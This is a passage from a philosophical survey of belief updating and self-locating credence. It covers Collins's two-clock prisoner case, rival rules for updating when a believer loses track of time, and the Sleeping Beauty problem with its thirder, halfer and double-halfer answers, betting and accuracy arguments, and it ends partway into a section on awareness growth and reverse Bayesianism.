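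But once the bookmaker is in the cell with an accurate watch, he can see which of the clocks is right, and he could make more money by betting on that. If he tells the prisoner that he always comes at 11:30, the prisoner can work out that midnight hasn't come and won't sell the ticket for less than $0.50. The bets are therefore not an explicit Dutch strategy.

A bookmaker without a watch has to return at a moment he can identify, such as when clock A reads 11:30. In three of the four possibilities, he can buy back the ticket for $0.33 and make $0.17. In the fourth, the light is off, and he loses $0.50 because he must pay $1 on a ticket he sold for $0.50. His average profit is zero, and no side bet that the prisoner considers fair could guarantee the bookmaker a profit. In *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (2004), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern considers the bookmaker's knowledge essential.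 He and Mark Tuttle had argued in 1993 that it makes no sense to talk of a probability without saying what the person on the other side of the bet knows.

### Forgetting and not knowing the time

Halpern approached such cases with a theory of how computers and people reason when they share no clock. In this theory, a history is one complete way events could unfold, and a point is a moment in a history. At each point, the learner's state contains all the information she can access.

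In this framework, a learner always knows the time if any two points that look the same to her occur at the same time. Halpern calls such cases synchronous and all others asynchronous. A learner has perfect recall if any two points that look the same to her follow the same sequence of earlier states. The sequence leaves out immediate repetitions, so she can have perfect recall without knowing how long she has spent in one state.

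The two conditions can fail separately. The man who forgot his dinner still knows the date, and Collins's prisoner doesn't know what time it is despite remembering the whole evening. Halpern argues that asynchrony causes its own problems in such cases, which economists had treated mainly as a problem about memory.

If a learner has perfect recall and always knows the time, her list of possible histories can only get shorter. Halpern shows that her credences in those histories then change by conditionalization. He proves a similar result for learners with perfect recall who don't know the time, if their credence in each history doesn't depend on how many indistinguishable moments it contains. That condition is controversial in Sleeping Beauty, because one history contains two such moments and the other contains one. In Collins's case, the clocks never show the same pair of readings twice in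 one history, so the condition makes no difference.

The prisoner's credence in heads therefore follows conditionalization throughout the evening. It stays at 1/2 until clock B reads midnight. If the light goes off then, he becomes certain of heads. If it stays on, he rules out "B right, heads", and his credence in heads falls to 1/3. When clock A reads midnight an hour later, his credence goes to 1 if the light goes off and to 0 if it stays on. Whenever his credence falls, it is because the light could have gone off and didn't. *Person moments make sense of anthropics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that none of Arntzenius's cases requires anything except conditionalizing on evidence. This is right about the prisoner's credence in heads, but his beliefs about what time it is now still need another rule.

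Arntzenius also argued that the prisoner doesn't trust his later beliefs. Suppose that at the start of the evening, the prisoner imagines having a credence of 1/3 at 11:30 that clock B is right. On that supposition, he should be certain that clock B is wrong, because he will have that credence at 11:30 only if clock A reads 11:30 then, in which case clock A is the accurate one.

Halpern answers that the prisoner should trust every later belief that he is aware of having. When his credence in clock B is 1/3, he doesn't know that it is 11:30, and if he found out, he would change that credence. In *Stopping to reflect*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2004, reprinted 2016) make essentially the same point with the mathematical idea of a stopping time, a moment that a learner can recognize when it arrives, using the information she has by then. The moment when clock A reads 11:30 is a stopping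 time for the prisoner, but 11:30 itself is not. *Avoiding Certain Frustration, Reflection, and the Cable Guy Paradox* similarly argues that a principle linking present opinions to expected future ones need not mention particular future times.

Halpern supports his answer by changing the story slightly. In his version, clock A shows the true time, and the light goes off when the jailer's clock reads midnight. The prisoner knows that the jailer's clock agrees with either A or B but doesn't know which. The prisoner now always knows the time, and the average of his possible credences at 11:30 is 1/2, as reflection requires. Yet he sees the same clocks and light as before, and his credences in heads are the same at every stage. Whether reflection is violated therefore seems to depend on which clock the storyteller uses to pick the moment at which the credences are averaged.

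Halpern also keeps a version of reflection for the original story. It requires only that the prisoner's present credence be some weighted average of the credences he might have at 11:30, and the weights need not be the probabilities of having them. A credence of 1/2 meets this requirement if all the weight is on 1/2 and none on 1/3. Halpern admits that these weights look strange. The principle is also too weak to be of much use, since it would have allowed the prisoner to start with a credence of 0.4 in heads.

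### Moving beliefs forward

To cover beliefs about the time as well, Meacham (2010), in *Unravelling the Tangled Web*, and Schwarz independently proposed a rule that takes account of time passing:

Cr_new(A) = Cr_old(A will be true at the next moment | E will be true at the next moment)

The "next moment" is the next point at which the believer receives information, which may be a second or a week away. Meacham assumes for simplicity that these moments form a discrete sequence, though he acknowledges that this leaves some hard questions aside.

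At 6:00 the woman watching the clock is certain that if it reads 6:01 at the next moment, it will then be 6:01. When she sees 6:01, the rule gives her a credence of 1 in "it is 6:01" and 0 in "it is 6:00". A claim such as "the coin landed heads" is true at the next moment if and only if it is true now. For such claims, the rule reduces to conditionalizing on the claim that E will be true at the next moment, which is what the prisoner did as he watched the light.

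Schwarz's *Belief update* describes the rule as two steps. The believer first moves each possibility she considers forward to its next moment, so that "it is 6:00" becomes "it is 6:01". She then conditionalizes on her new evidence as usual. She doesn't have to know how far to move the possibilities, because each one specifies when its next moment is.

Other rules make the later self decide how much time has passed and move the old credences forward by that amount. Schwarz argues that such rules go wrong for a patient whom doctors are about to put into a coma. She is 90% confident that they will wake her after a week and 10% confident that they will wake her after a day. She also knows that it will feel like a day or two in either case. The feeling is therefore no evidence of how long she slept, and when she wakes she should still be 90% confident that a week has passed.

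But suppose that, when she wakes, her sense of time gives probability 0.9 to one day and 0.01 to a week. If she uses these numbers to move her old credences forward, "a day" gets 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, and "a week" gets 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009. After she conditionalizes on having just woken up, she is about 91% confident that only a day has passed. The rule proposed by Meacham and Schwarz avoids this mistake by treating her sense of time as evidence like any other. The feeling was certain to occur after either a day or a week, so it favors neither. The rule can treat the prisoner's feeling that it is late in the same way, though that feeling is more likely at some times than at others.

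Schwarz (2012), in *Changing minds in a changing world*, argues that the familiar arguments for conditionalization lead to the new rule when the believer's evidence can include facts about where and when she is. The accuracy argument uses the same calculation as for the football fan, but starts from the believer's credence that A will be true at the next moment, given that E will be true then. She minimizes her expected squared error by planning to adopt that credence in A if she learns E. In *Dynamic rationality*, Schwarz says he has shown that, under the usual idealizations, no other rule does as well in expected accuracy. He also says that a believer is safe from diachronic Dutch books if and only if she follows the new rule.

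Like the arguments for conditionalization, these results support only a plan. Schwarz says that, as far as he knows, he and Meacham haven't convinced anyone. He attributes this to widespread doubt that any norm directly links past beliefs to present ones.

### Replacing "now"

Titelbaum translates claims about the present into claims whose truth value stays the same. He assigns credences to sentences, so "it is sunny today" and "it is sunny on Monday" can have different credences even on a Monday. If the believer is certain that today is Monday, she can replace the first sentence with the second. She then applies his restricted form of conditionalization to the sentences with fixed truth values and translates the results back.

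The prisoner doesn't know the time, but he can replace "now" with "when clock A reads 11:30". His evidence that the light is on now becomes "the light is on when clock A reads 11:30". Conditionalizing on this gives him a credence of 1/3 in heads. "Midnight has passed" becomes "midnight has passed when clock A reads 11:30", which is true only if clock B is right, so his credence in it also falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The shifting rule gives the same answers. The writer who looks up from her work to find it dark could likewise describe the moment as "when I looked up", without knowing whether it was Wednesday or Thursday.

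The translation helps explain how someone can learn about a coin by losing track of time. Titelbaum discusses the view that people who learn only about their own place in the world should never change their credences about anything else. He rejects this view because of Sleeping Beauty. But the prisoner with two clocks is not a counterexample to it, because by the time clock A reads 11:30, the prisoner has learned how the light behaved at a particular clock reading, which is a fact about the world.

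Schwarz counts Titelbaum, Halpern and several others as defenders of a rival to the shifting rule. On Schwarz's description, the rival first rules out every world in which the new evidence is never true, then moves the believer, in each remaining world, to the moment when the evidence is true. For example, a woman might know at noon that a bell will ring once, at one o'clock if a coin landed heads and at two o'clock if it landed tails. She will next learn something at one o'clock, when she will hear either the bell or silence. If the bell rings then and her evidence is just "a bell is ringing", the rival rules out nothing, because the bell rings at some point in both worlds, and her credence in heads stays at 1/2. The shifting rule raises her credence to 1, because at noon she was certain that if the bell rang at the next moment, the coin had landed heads.

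Defenders of the rival can reply that a woman who has kept track of the time also has "it is one o'clock" as evidence, and that this gives her a credence of 1 too. They then disagree with Schwarz about how she keeps track of the time. On their account she needs present evidence of it, whereas on Schwarz's she only needs beliefs that have moved forward in step with events. Schwarz says he has a Dutch book against believers who follow the rival.

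Each method also makes an assumption that can fail. The shifting rule assumes that each possibility has a single next moment. A believer who splits into two people has two next moments, and Schwarz (2014), in *Belief update across fission*, extends the rule to that case. Titelbaum's method requires a description that the believer is certain fits exactly one moment. Collins's prisoner has such a description for every minute of the evening, but the prisoner with only his sense of time may not, because the same feeling of lateness could come at 11:30 and again at 12:15.

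## Sleeping Beauty

In the best-known puzzle about self-locating belief, the believer may have no description that fits only her present moment. On Sunday, Sleeping Beauty agrees to an experiment in which researchers will toss a fair coin once she is asleep. If it lands heads, they will wake her briefly on Monday and then let her sleep until Wednesday. If it lands tails, they will wake her briefly on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her briefly again on Tuesday. Every waking will seem the same to her, and she knows all this in advance. The puzzle is what her credence in heads should be when she wakes during the experiment.

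The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein discussed the problem in 1997, and Elga brought it to philosophers' attention in 2000. Nobody disputes that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 on Sunday. Thirders think it should be 1/3 when she wakes, and halfers think it should still be 1/2.

### The argument for 1/3

In 1,000 runs of the experiment, the coin would land heads about 500 times and tails about 500 times. Beauty would wake about 1,500 times, and only about 500 of those wakings would follow heads. A halfer can reply that the coin still landed heads in about half of the runs. As Halpern points out, "half the trials" and "half the time" are always equal only for someone who knows what time it is.

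Elga's main argument considers a single run of the experiment. When Beauty wakes, there are three possibilities: Monday and heads, Monday and tails, or Tuesday and tails. If she learned that it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely. The experimenters will wake her on Monday in any case, so they could wait until Monday night to toss the coin, and she would then be thinking about a fair coin that nobody had tossed yet. She should therefore give the two Monday possibilities the same credence even before she learns the day. If she learned instead that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so the two tails possibilities should have the same credence too. All three possibilities therefore get equal credence, and her credence in heads should be 1/3.

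The argument depends almost entirely on giving the two Monday possibilities equal credence. Once Beauty does so, she can keep a credence of 1/2 in heads only by giving Tuesday zero credence, an observation that Halpern credits to Hájek.

Halpern also gives a more extreme example, in which the coin has a 99% chance of heads and the experimenters will wake her once after heads and 9,900 times after tails. On Sunday she is 99% confident of heads. When she wakes up, as she knew she would, by Elga's reasoning she should be 99% confident of tails.

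Halpern objects that Beauty doesn't in fact learn that it is Monday. Elga infers what she should think on the supposition that it is Monday from what she should think on learning it, and these can differ. Halpern borrows an example about a man who thinks his wife is much cleverer than he is. Supposing that she is unfaithful, he is confident that he will never find out, but he could hardly stay confident of that if he learned that she was unfaithful. The example shows that Elga's step needs a defence, but not that it is wrong in Beauty's case.

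### Lewis's 1/2, and 2/3 on Monday

Lewis replied to Elga in 2001 that Beauty's credence in heads should stay at 1/2 when she wakes up. He argued that she learns nothing then that bears on the coin, because she already knew on Sunday that she would wake up at least once without knowing the day. If she divides her credence in tails evenly between the two days, "Monday and tails" and "Tuesday and tails" get 1/4 each.

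Suppose the experimenters then tell her that it is Monday. She rules out "Tuesday and tails" and conditionalizes:

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3

So Lewis's Beauty is 2/3 confident that a fair coin landed heads. If the experimenters have put off the toss until Monday night, she is 2/3 confident that a fair coin is about to land heads, which many people find hard to believe.

Both Elga's answer and Lewis's conflict with the reflection principle. A thirder knows on Sunday that her credence in heads will be 1/3 on Monday morning, but her credence is still 1/2 that day. Elga took this to be a counterexample to the principle. In *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (2015), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explains why he thinks Lewis's conflict is more serious. The thirder doesn't know on Monday morning that it is Monday, so she is in the same position as the prisoner at 11:30. Lewis's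 Beauty, however, knows what day it is when her credence in heads is 2/3.

Bradley (2007), in *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or Tom Bayes Meets John Perry*, gives the most systematic defence of Lewis's two answers, treating them as consequences of two general rules. The first covers changes that a believer sees coming. A passenger on a rollercoaster can see the top of the loop ahead and is certain that he will reach it. When he gets there, he comes to believe "I am at the top", but this gives him no reason to change his mind about anything except where he is. The second rule says that a believer who learns a self-locating fact about which she was uncertain should conditionalize on it, and her other beliefs may change as a result. Beauty was certain that she would wake up, so waking leaves her credence in heads at 1/2. Once awake, she is uncertain what day it is, so hearing "it is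 Monday" can raise her credence in heads to 2/3.

Bradley also insists that we consider how a believer gets her evidence. Suppose an inspector visits the laboratory on Monday or Tuesday, chosen at random, and finds Beauty awake. He might have found her asleep if the coin had landed heads, but not if it had landed tails, so his credence in heads should fall to 1/3. Beauty could not have found herself asleep, so a halfer can say that the thirder mistakenly treats her evidence as if it were the inspector's.

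This is a strong defence of conditionalization, because it explains why the professor's clock should affect only his beliefs about the time, while a lost traveller can learn a good deal from a signpost about how she got there. It is weakest when applied to Beauty's waking. Bradley admits that his problem cases don't match the rollercoaster exactly, because the believer doesn't learn precisely where she is. The passenger at the top of the loop knows that he is at the top, whereas Beauty has gone from knowing that it is Sunday to not knowing the day. Another drawback is that the same rules lead Bradley to accept the Doomsday Argument, on which learning which human being one is should change one's beliefs about the long-term future of humanity.

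### Keeping 1/2 throughout

Nick Bostrom and Meacham hold that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes and should stay at 1/2 when she hears that it is Monday. This position is called double halfing. They agree with Lewis that waking is no evidence about the coin, and with Elga that someone who knows it is Monday should consider heads and tails equally likely.

The difficulty is that "it is Monday" rules out one of the tails possibilities and none of the heads possibilities. If the experimenters would wake her a million times after tails, learning that this is her first waking rules out 99.9999% of the tails possibilities, yet her credence in tails doesn't change. *Sleeping beauty should remain pure*, an essay on Bostrom's version, objects that this seems to give up conditionalization. Bostrom answers that Beauty's position changes when she learns which waking it is, so her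 credences before and after need not fit together in the usual way, but the essay replies that they should.

A simple rule, which Briggs named the Halfer Rule, yields the double halfer's answers. The believer assigns zero probability to every possible world that her evidence excludes and scales up the probabilities of the rest, keeping their ratios the same. Evidence about where she is in a world counts only if it excludes a whole world. The heads world and the tails world both contain a Monday waking, so hearing "it is Monday" excludes neither.

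Conitzer devised a counterexample with two fair coins. The experimenters toss both on Sunday and wake Beauty on Monday and Tuesday regardless of how the coins land. Before they wake her on Tuesday, they erase her memory of Monday's waking. They show her how coin one landed on Monday and how coin two landed on Tuesday. She can't tell the coins apart, so she doesn't learn which day it is.

| | Both heads | Heads, then tails | Tails, then heads | Both tails |
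|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | sees heads | sees heads | sees tails | sees tails |
| Tuesday | sees heads | sees tails | sees heads | sees tails |

Suppose Beauty wakes up and sees heads. Her credence that the two coins landed the same way should, it seems, be 1/2, because how one fair coin landed is no evidence about whether the other matches it. But under the Halfer Rule, she excludes only the world where both landed tails. The coins match in one of the three equally probable worlds that remain, so her credence falls to 1/3. It falls to 1/3 for the same reason if she sees tails, so she knows on Sunday that her credence will drop whatever she sees.

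The problem gets worse if the experimenters tell her the day a few minutes later. If she saw heads and it is Monday, the remaining worlds are "both heads" and "heads, then tails", so her credence returns to 1/2. She could foresee that as well. A bookmaker could buy from her, for about $0.33, a ticket that pays $1 if the coins match, and sell it back to her for $0.50 after she hears the day. She would lose about $0.17 without sleeping or forgetting anything in between. Thirders avoid this problem because their credence is already 1/2 before they hear the day. Across the four equally probable worlds, Beauty sees heads at four wakings, and the coins match at two of them.

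Conitzer considers a way for halfers to escape. They could treat Beauty's present waking as if someone had drawn it at random from all her wakings in the actual world. If both coins landed heads, she was certain to see heads, and if only one did, the chance was 1/2. Since each world started with 1/4, her credence that both landed heads becomes

(1 × 1/4) / (1 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 1/2

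This is the right result, but random drawing is incompatible with the third position. In the original story, a random waking is certain to be on Monday after heads and has a 1/2 chance of it after tails, so hearing "it is Monday" would raise her credence in heads to Lewis's 2/3. Conitzer notes the further problem that, in a case John Pittard devised, the same method makes two people disagree even though they have the same information.

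In 2012, Titelbaum raised a different problem for double halfers. In his version, the experimenters also toss a coin on Tuesday, which has no effect on anything. If Beauty wakes with a credence of 1/2 in "Monday and heads" and 1/4 in "Tuesday and tails on Monday", her credence that today's toss lands heads is 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2, or 5/8. A thirder's credence is 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/2.

Joel Pust accepted this result in 2023 but denied that it was a problem for halfers in particular. Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, replies that it is. Double halfers have to say that Beauty may set her credence by the known chances when she thinks about "Monday's toss" but not when she thinks about "today's toss", and explain the difference.

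### Evidence and starting points

All three positions can claim to conditionalize, but they start from different credences and count different things as evidence.

| | Elga's answer | Lewis's answer | Double halfing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads on waking | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Heads on hearing "it is Monday" | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Starting credence | a prior over days and outcomes | Sunday's on waking, then the waking credence | Sunday's, in whole worlds |
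| Evidence that bears on the coin | "I am awake today" | none on waking, then "it is Monday" | only what excludes a whole world |

Elga did not think that Beauty learns anything new about the coin when she wakes, but other thirders, such as Terry Horgan, think that she does. Schwarz (2025) sets out their reasoning in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*. On its own, the description of the experiment equally supports all four combinations of coin result (heads or tails) and day (Monday or Tuesday). Beauty's being awake rules out "Tuesday and heads". The other three remain equally probable, so the probability of heads is 1/3.

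This is ordinary conditionalization, but it starts from an ur-prior, like the one that gave the forgetful diner his credence of 0.1. It does not start from Beauty's credences on Sunday, when she was certain that it was Sunday. Pust objects that "Tuesday and heads" was never a possibility for Beauty, because she would be unconscious. Schwarz replies that she could be dreaming.

The shifting rule that Meacham and Schwarz proposed leads to a fourth view. On Sunday night, Beauty is certain that her next moment will be on Monday. If she shifts her Sunday beliefs forward, she wakes up with a credence of 1/2 in heads and certainty that it is Monday. Schwarz calls this view steadfast halfing, and Patrick Hawley defended it in 2013. Beauty is right about the day on Monday, but after tails the experimenters return her to the same state on Tuesday, and she is then certain of the wrong day.

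### Bets at every waking

Hitchcock tried to settle the matter by imagining a bookmaker who knows no more than Beauty. On Sunday, the bookmaker offers her a bet that wins her $15 if the coin lands tails and loses her $15 if it lands heads. Each time she wakes, he offers her another bet that wins her $10 if the coin landed heads and loses her $10 if it landed tails. If her credence in heads is 1/2 each time, she considers all the bets fair.

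| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | −$15 | +$15 |
| Monday's bet | +$10 | −$10 |
| Tuesday's bet | no bet | −$10 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

She loses $5 whether the coin lands heads or tails. A thirder would turn down the waking bets because she would risk no more than $5 on tails to win $10 on heads. With those stakes, she would lose $5 overall if the coin landed heads but gain $5 if it landed tails.

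Kai Draper and Pust constructed a simpler set of bets against Lewis. Suppose Beauty accepts the same bet on Sunday and then hears on Monday that it is Monday. On Lewis's view, her credence in heads is now 2/3, so she considers it fair to win $10 if the coin landed heads and lose $20 if it landed tails. If it landed heads, she has lost $15 and won $10, and if it landed tails, she has won $15 and lost $20. She again loses $5 either way, but the bookmaker makes only one bet after Sunday, on a day that she can identify. A double halfer avoids this loss because her credence in heads on Monday is still 1/2, but she too loses money on Hitchcock's bets.

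Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb replied to Hitchcock in 2006 that the odds at which someone should bet can differ from her credences. A sensible person would refuse a $10 bet on heads if the stake doubled whenever the coin landed tails, though she would be no less confident of heads than before. Hitchcock's waking bets work the same way, because Beauty makes the bet twice if she loses and once if she wins. In a similar example from Halpern, Beauty earns $1 for each correct guess about the coin. She should always guess tails, even if she thinks heads and tails equally likely, because that earns her $1 on average, while always guessing heads earns $0.50. If she is instead paid only once per experiment, she has no reason to prefer either guess. Bradley and Leitgeb's reply doesn't help Lewis against Draper and Pust, because they don't repeat their Monday bet.

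Whether Beauty should take the repetition into account depends on how she ought to make decisions. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would cause, while evidential decision theory evaluates it by what one should expect given that one performs it. A halfer who follows causal decision theory will accept Hitchcock's waking bet, because she reasons that her choice now can't affect her choice at any other waking, and so weighs a possible gain of $10 against a possible loss of $10. If she follows evidential decision theory instead, she takes her accepting now as a sign that she accepts at every waking, so she weighs a gain of $10 against a loss of $20 and declines.

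Briggs argued in 2010 that the betting argument supports 1/3 for people who follow causal decision theory and 1/2 for people who follow evidential decision theory. A thirder who follows evidential decision theory counts tails twice, once in her credence and again in her stakes, because tails means she wins the same bet at two wakings. She would accept a bet at each waking that wins her $5 if the coin landed tails and loses her $20 if it landed heads, because 2/3 × $10 equals 1/3 × $20. If she has also bet $15 on heads at even odds on Sunday, she loses $5 however the coin lands.

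Halpern argues that a bookmaker can also exploit a thirder by settling the waking bet only once. On Sunday, the thirder pays $15 for a ticket that returns $30 if the coin lands heads. At each waking, she agrees to pay $20 for a ticket that returns $30 if the coin landed tails, on the understanding that two purchases count as one. She loses $5 overall either way, because she gains $15 and loses $20 after heads, and loses $15 and gains $10 after tails.

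But a causal decision theorist's choice depends on what happens if she accepts at only one of the two wakings, which Schwarz's version specifies. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that pays her $8 if the coin lands heads and costs her $7 if it lands tails. At each waking she may say "deal". If the coin landed heads and she says it on Monday, she loses $9. If it landed tails, she gains a single $6 if she says it on both days and nothing if she says it on only one. Suppose she is sure that, after tails, she says "deal" at the other waking too. As a thirder, she then expects to gain 2/3 × $6 − 1/3 × $9, or $1, by saying it now. If she does, she ends up $1 worse off whichever way the coin landed. She needs to be at least 75% confident that she says "deal" at the other waking for it to be worth saying now. If she is confident that she stays silent then, she does best to stay silent now too, and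 she avoids the sure loss. Milano argues in *Bayesian Beauty* that if we represent the problem correctly, the thirder satisfies the standard Bayesian principles and isn't open to diachronic Dutch books.

Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves a theorem about what he calls additive games, in which what Beauty does at one waking doesn't affect what happens at another, and the payoffs add up. In every such game, a thirder who follows causal decision theory maximizes her expected payout, as calculated on Sunday, while a halfer who follows it sometimes doesn't. Since the thirder could refuse every bet and lose nothing, no set of additive bets can guarantee her a loss. Halpern's and Schwarz's bets are not additive, because what she gains by accepting at one waking depends on what she does at the other.

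Conitzer shows that outside additive games, payouts are a poor guide to credences. In one of his games, which has no coin toss, Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she is sure that her presses at the other two wakings match each other. If both are Left, pressing Right now brings $300 instead of $200. If both are Right, pressing Right now brings $100 instead of nothing. So if she follows causal decision theory, she presses Right every time and gets $100, though she could have had $200 by always pressing Left. She makes this mistake whatever her credences about which day it is.

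In a variation, a coin with a 99% chance of heads decides whether Beauty plays this game or one that rewards her for pressing Left. A Beauty who wrongly thinks the chance of heads is 1% presses Left and earns about $200 on average, while one who has the chances right presses Right and earns $99. The higher earnings don't make the mistaken credence correct. Conitzer doesn't think his theorem settles the puzzle. It shows that 1/3 is the right number to use when each waking adds its own payoff. Halfers such as Bradley and Leitgeb could accept this and still deny that 1/3 is Beauty's credence.

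Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder*, proposes that Beauty should use the Kelly criterion, which maximizes the growth rate of her money instead of the expected value of her bets. Suppose she stakes a fraction f of her money on tails at even odds at every waking. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1 − f, and tails multiplies it by (1 + f)². Over many experiments, her money grows fastest when f is 1/3, which is also the Kelly stake for a single bet by someone with credence 2/3 in tails. But tails still brings two bets, so a halfer can give the same reply as before.

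### Total and average error

Measuring accuracy leads to a similar choice. Let x be Beauty's credence in heads when she wakes. After tails she has this credence twice. If we add up the squared errors from all her wakings, the expected total is

1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/2 × 2x² = 1/3 + 3/2 × (x − 1/3)²

which is lowest when x is 1/3. If we take the average error per waking within each outcome, the two tails wakings together count as much as the single heads waking, and the expected error is

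1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/2 × x² = 1/4 + (x − 1/2)²

which is lowest when x is 1/2. Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton made this comparison in 2005 and thought both ways of scoring defensible.

Schwarz argues for averaging errors rather than adding them up. He imagines Fred, who lives on a planet with two moons. While Fred sleeps, a machine will scan and destroy his body and build a copy on one moon. If a fair coin lands tails, it will build another copy on the other moon. As in Arntzenius's duplication case, adding up errors would move Fred's credence in tails from 1/2 to 2/3, although he learns nothing unexpected. In the same way, anyone unsure about the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which people constantly split into copies, would have to become more and more confident of it just by living. Adding up errors also ranks outcomes strangely. One person with a squared error of 0.81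 would be better, by total error, than 100 people with an error of 0.01 each, because their errors add up to 1.

These are good reasons to distrust totals, but averages can mislead too. Schwarz mentions a person who will die soon after waking if a coin lands heads and live a long life if it lands tails. If we averaged over all her future beliefs, her first belief after waking would count for much more after heads than after tails, so she should wake up confident of heads. He therefore averages only over the states that result directly from the update, and he says he has no fully general rule.

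His measure also supports Lewis's 2/3. Suppose Beauty always learns the day as soon as she wakes. Let y be her credence in heads on hearing "it is Monday". Leaving out Tuesday, when she can be certain of tails and make no error, the expected average error is

1/2 × (1 − y)² + 1/4 × y²

which is lowest when y is 2/3. Double halfers will ask why her belief on Monday should count for half as much after tails as after heads, given that she can now tell Monday from Tuesday. If it counted equally, the best credence would be 1/2. So the accuracy argument doesn't choose between the three positions until we decide how much each waking counts, and that is largely what they disagree about.

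### Sunday's beliefs or Monday's evidence

Schwarz thinks that the two camps have been answering different questions. Halfers ask how Beauty's Sunday beliefs should change overnight, and he thinks the best answer is 1/2. Thirders ask how far her evidence on Monday supports heads, and he thinks the best answer is 1/3. On his view, her credence in heads should be 1/2 if her earlier beliefs constrain her later ones, and 1/3 if only her present state matters, as time-slice theorists hold. Schwarz first argued for this in a 2009 talk, and according to his *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, the resulting paper is forthcoming in *Noûs*.

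An argument for 1/3 by Cian Dorr and others shows where the two approaches disagree. In their variation, the experimenters wake Beauty on both days and erase her memory of Monday however the coin lands, but if it landed heads, they give her a signal soon after she wakes on Tuesday. When she wakes, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the four combinations of day and outcome are equally likely. When no signal comes, she rules out "Tuesday and heads" and moves to 1/3. She now seems to have the same evidence about the coin as in the original story, so her credence there should be 1/3 too. Schwarz agrees that the evidence is the same and that 1/3 is right in the variation. But in the variation, she will wake on Tuesday with the same credence she woke with on Monday, however the coin landed, while in the original this happens only after tails. Schwarz argues that this difference matters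 for someone updating from Sunday.

Schwarz argues that the risk of losing information is enough to make Beauty unsure of the day, even if the coin lands heads and she loses no memory. In that case nobody interferes with her beliefs, so she could follow the shifting rule and be certain that it is Monday. But Schwarz holds that what is rational can't depend on how an ordinary coin landed. If it could, then by the same measure of accuracy she ought to be certain of heads whenever the coin had landed heads.

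His diagnosis is attractive because it explains why such a simple problem has divided people for so long, but it doesn't fit the two camps exactly. Titelbaum, Spohn and several others have derived 1/3 from rules that do link earlier beliefs to later ones. Schwarz objects that some of these rules use Beauty's earlier beliefs to constrain what she believes about the coin, but have her work out the day without them. Rejecting all such links, meanwhile, leads to 1/3 only if ordinary Bayesian reasoning applies to self-locating claims. Meacham and David Builes have suggested that it doesn't.

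Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, challenges Schwarz with principles that followers of Lewis accept. Suppose Beauty dreams during the experiment, and while dreaming she has a credence of 1/2 in heads. Being woken today is then evidence against heads, because after heads there is a day on which nobody wakes her. Her credence should therefore fall below 1/2. With two further assumptions about her dreaming credences, Ackermans derives exactly 1/3. Schwarz's paper contains the start of a reply. He says his argument would hold even if Beauty were awake on the Tuesday after heads, as long as nobody had reset her memory, because it depends on how often the credence she forms on Sunday night comes back.

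Most people would expect Beauty's credence in heads to be 1/2 by Wednesday, when the experiment is over, which means that a thirder's credence goes from 1/2 to 1/3 and back. Kenny Easwaran pointed out an awkward consequence of Schwarz's own account, whose comparison with Fred seems to lead to 2/3. Suppose that the next night, after tails, the machine destroys the copy of Fred on the first moon and sends only the other one on. When Fred wakes up again, he can rule out having been the destroyed copy. That leaves 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for tails, so his credence in heads rises to 2/3. Schwarz accepts this for Fred but not for Beauty, who was never in danger and can't treat waking on Wednesday as a lucky escape. He thinks her credence should be 1/2, though he isn't sure how to prove it if she follows causal decision theory.

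## A friend whose politics fit none of the options considered

Sleeping Beauty doesn't know what day it is when she wakes, but on Sunday she could have listed every situation in which she might wake up. People often discover possibilities that they couldn't have listed beforehand. Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, describes someone who thinks her friend Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. Suppose her credences in these options are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If she learned that Jan isn't a conservative, she could conditionalize as usual. Instead, she comes across the idea of a leftist for the first time and realizes that Jan might be one, though she has learned nothing new about Jan. Philosophers call this awareness growth.

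### Nothing to put in the formula

Like the believer who finds her die leaning on its edge, the woman has no old credence in the new possibility to put into the formula. It is also unclear what E would be, since she has learned nothing about Jan. It doesn't help to say that she implicitly gave "Jan is a leftist" a credence of 0 because her other credences already added up to 1. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, points out that physicists who had never thought of general relativity before Einstein proposed it would then have been stuck at 0 and could never have come to believe it. If we instead imagine a believer who has had a credence in every possible theory from the start, no theory could ever be new to her.

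Some philosophers think that a body of evidence supports just one set of credences, as Hedden assumed in explaining what is wrong with Fickle Frank. If they are right, the woman can set aside her old credences and ask only what her evidence supports now that she knows of four options. On one version of this view, she should spread her credence as evenly as her evidence allows, which would mean 1/4 for each option if she knew nothing relevant about Jan. Pettigrew therefore thinks that the problem arises only for people who believe that the same evidence can permit different credences.

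### Keeping the old ratios

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule that they called reverse Bayesianism. Where conditionalization removes options and scales up the rest, reverse Bayesianism adds options and scales down the old ones, keeping their ratios. For any two old options A and B with credences above 0,

Cr_new(A) / Cr_new(B) = Cr_old(A) / Cr_old(B)

If the woman gives "leftist" a credence of 0.2, her credences in the old options must sum to 0.8, so she multiplies each of them by 0.8.

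| | Liberal | Centrist | Conservative | Leftist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | no credence |
| After thinking of leftists | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| After learning that Jan isn't one | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |

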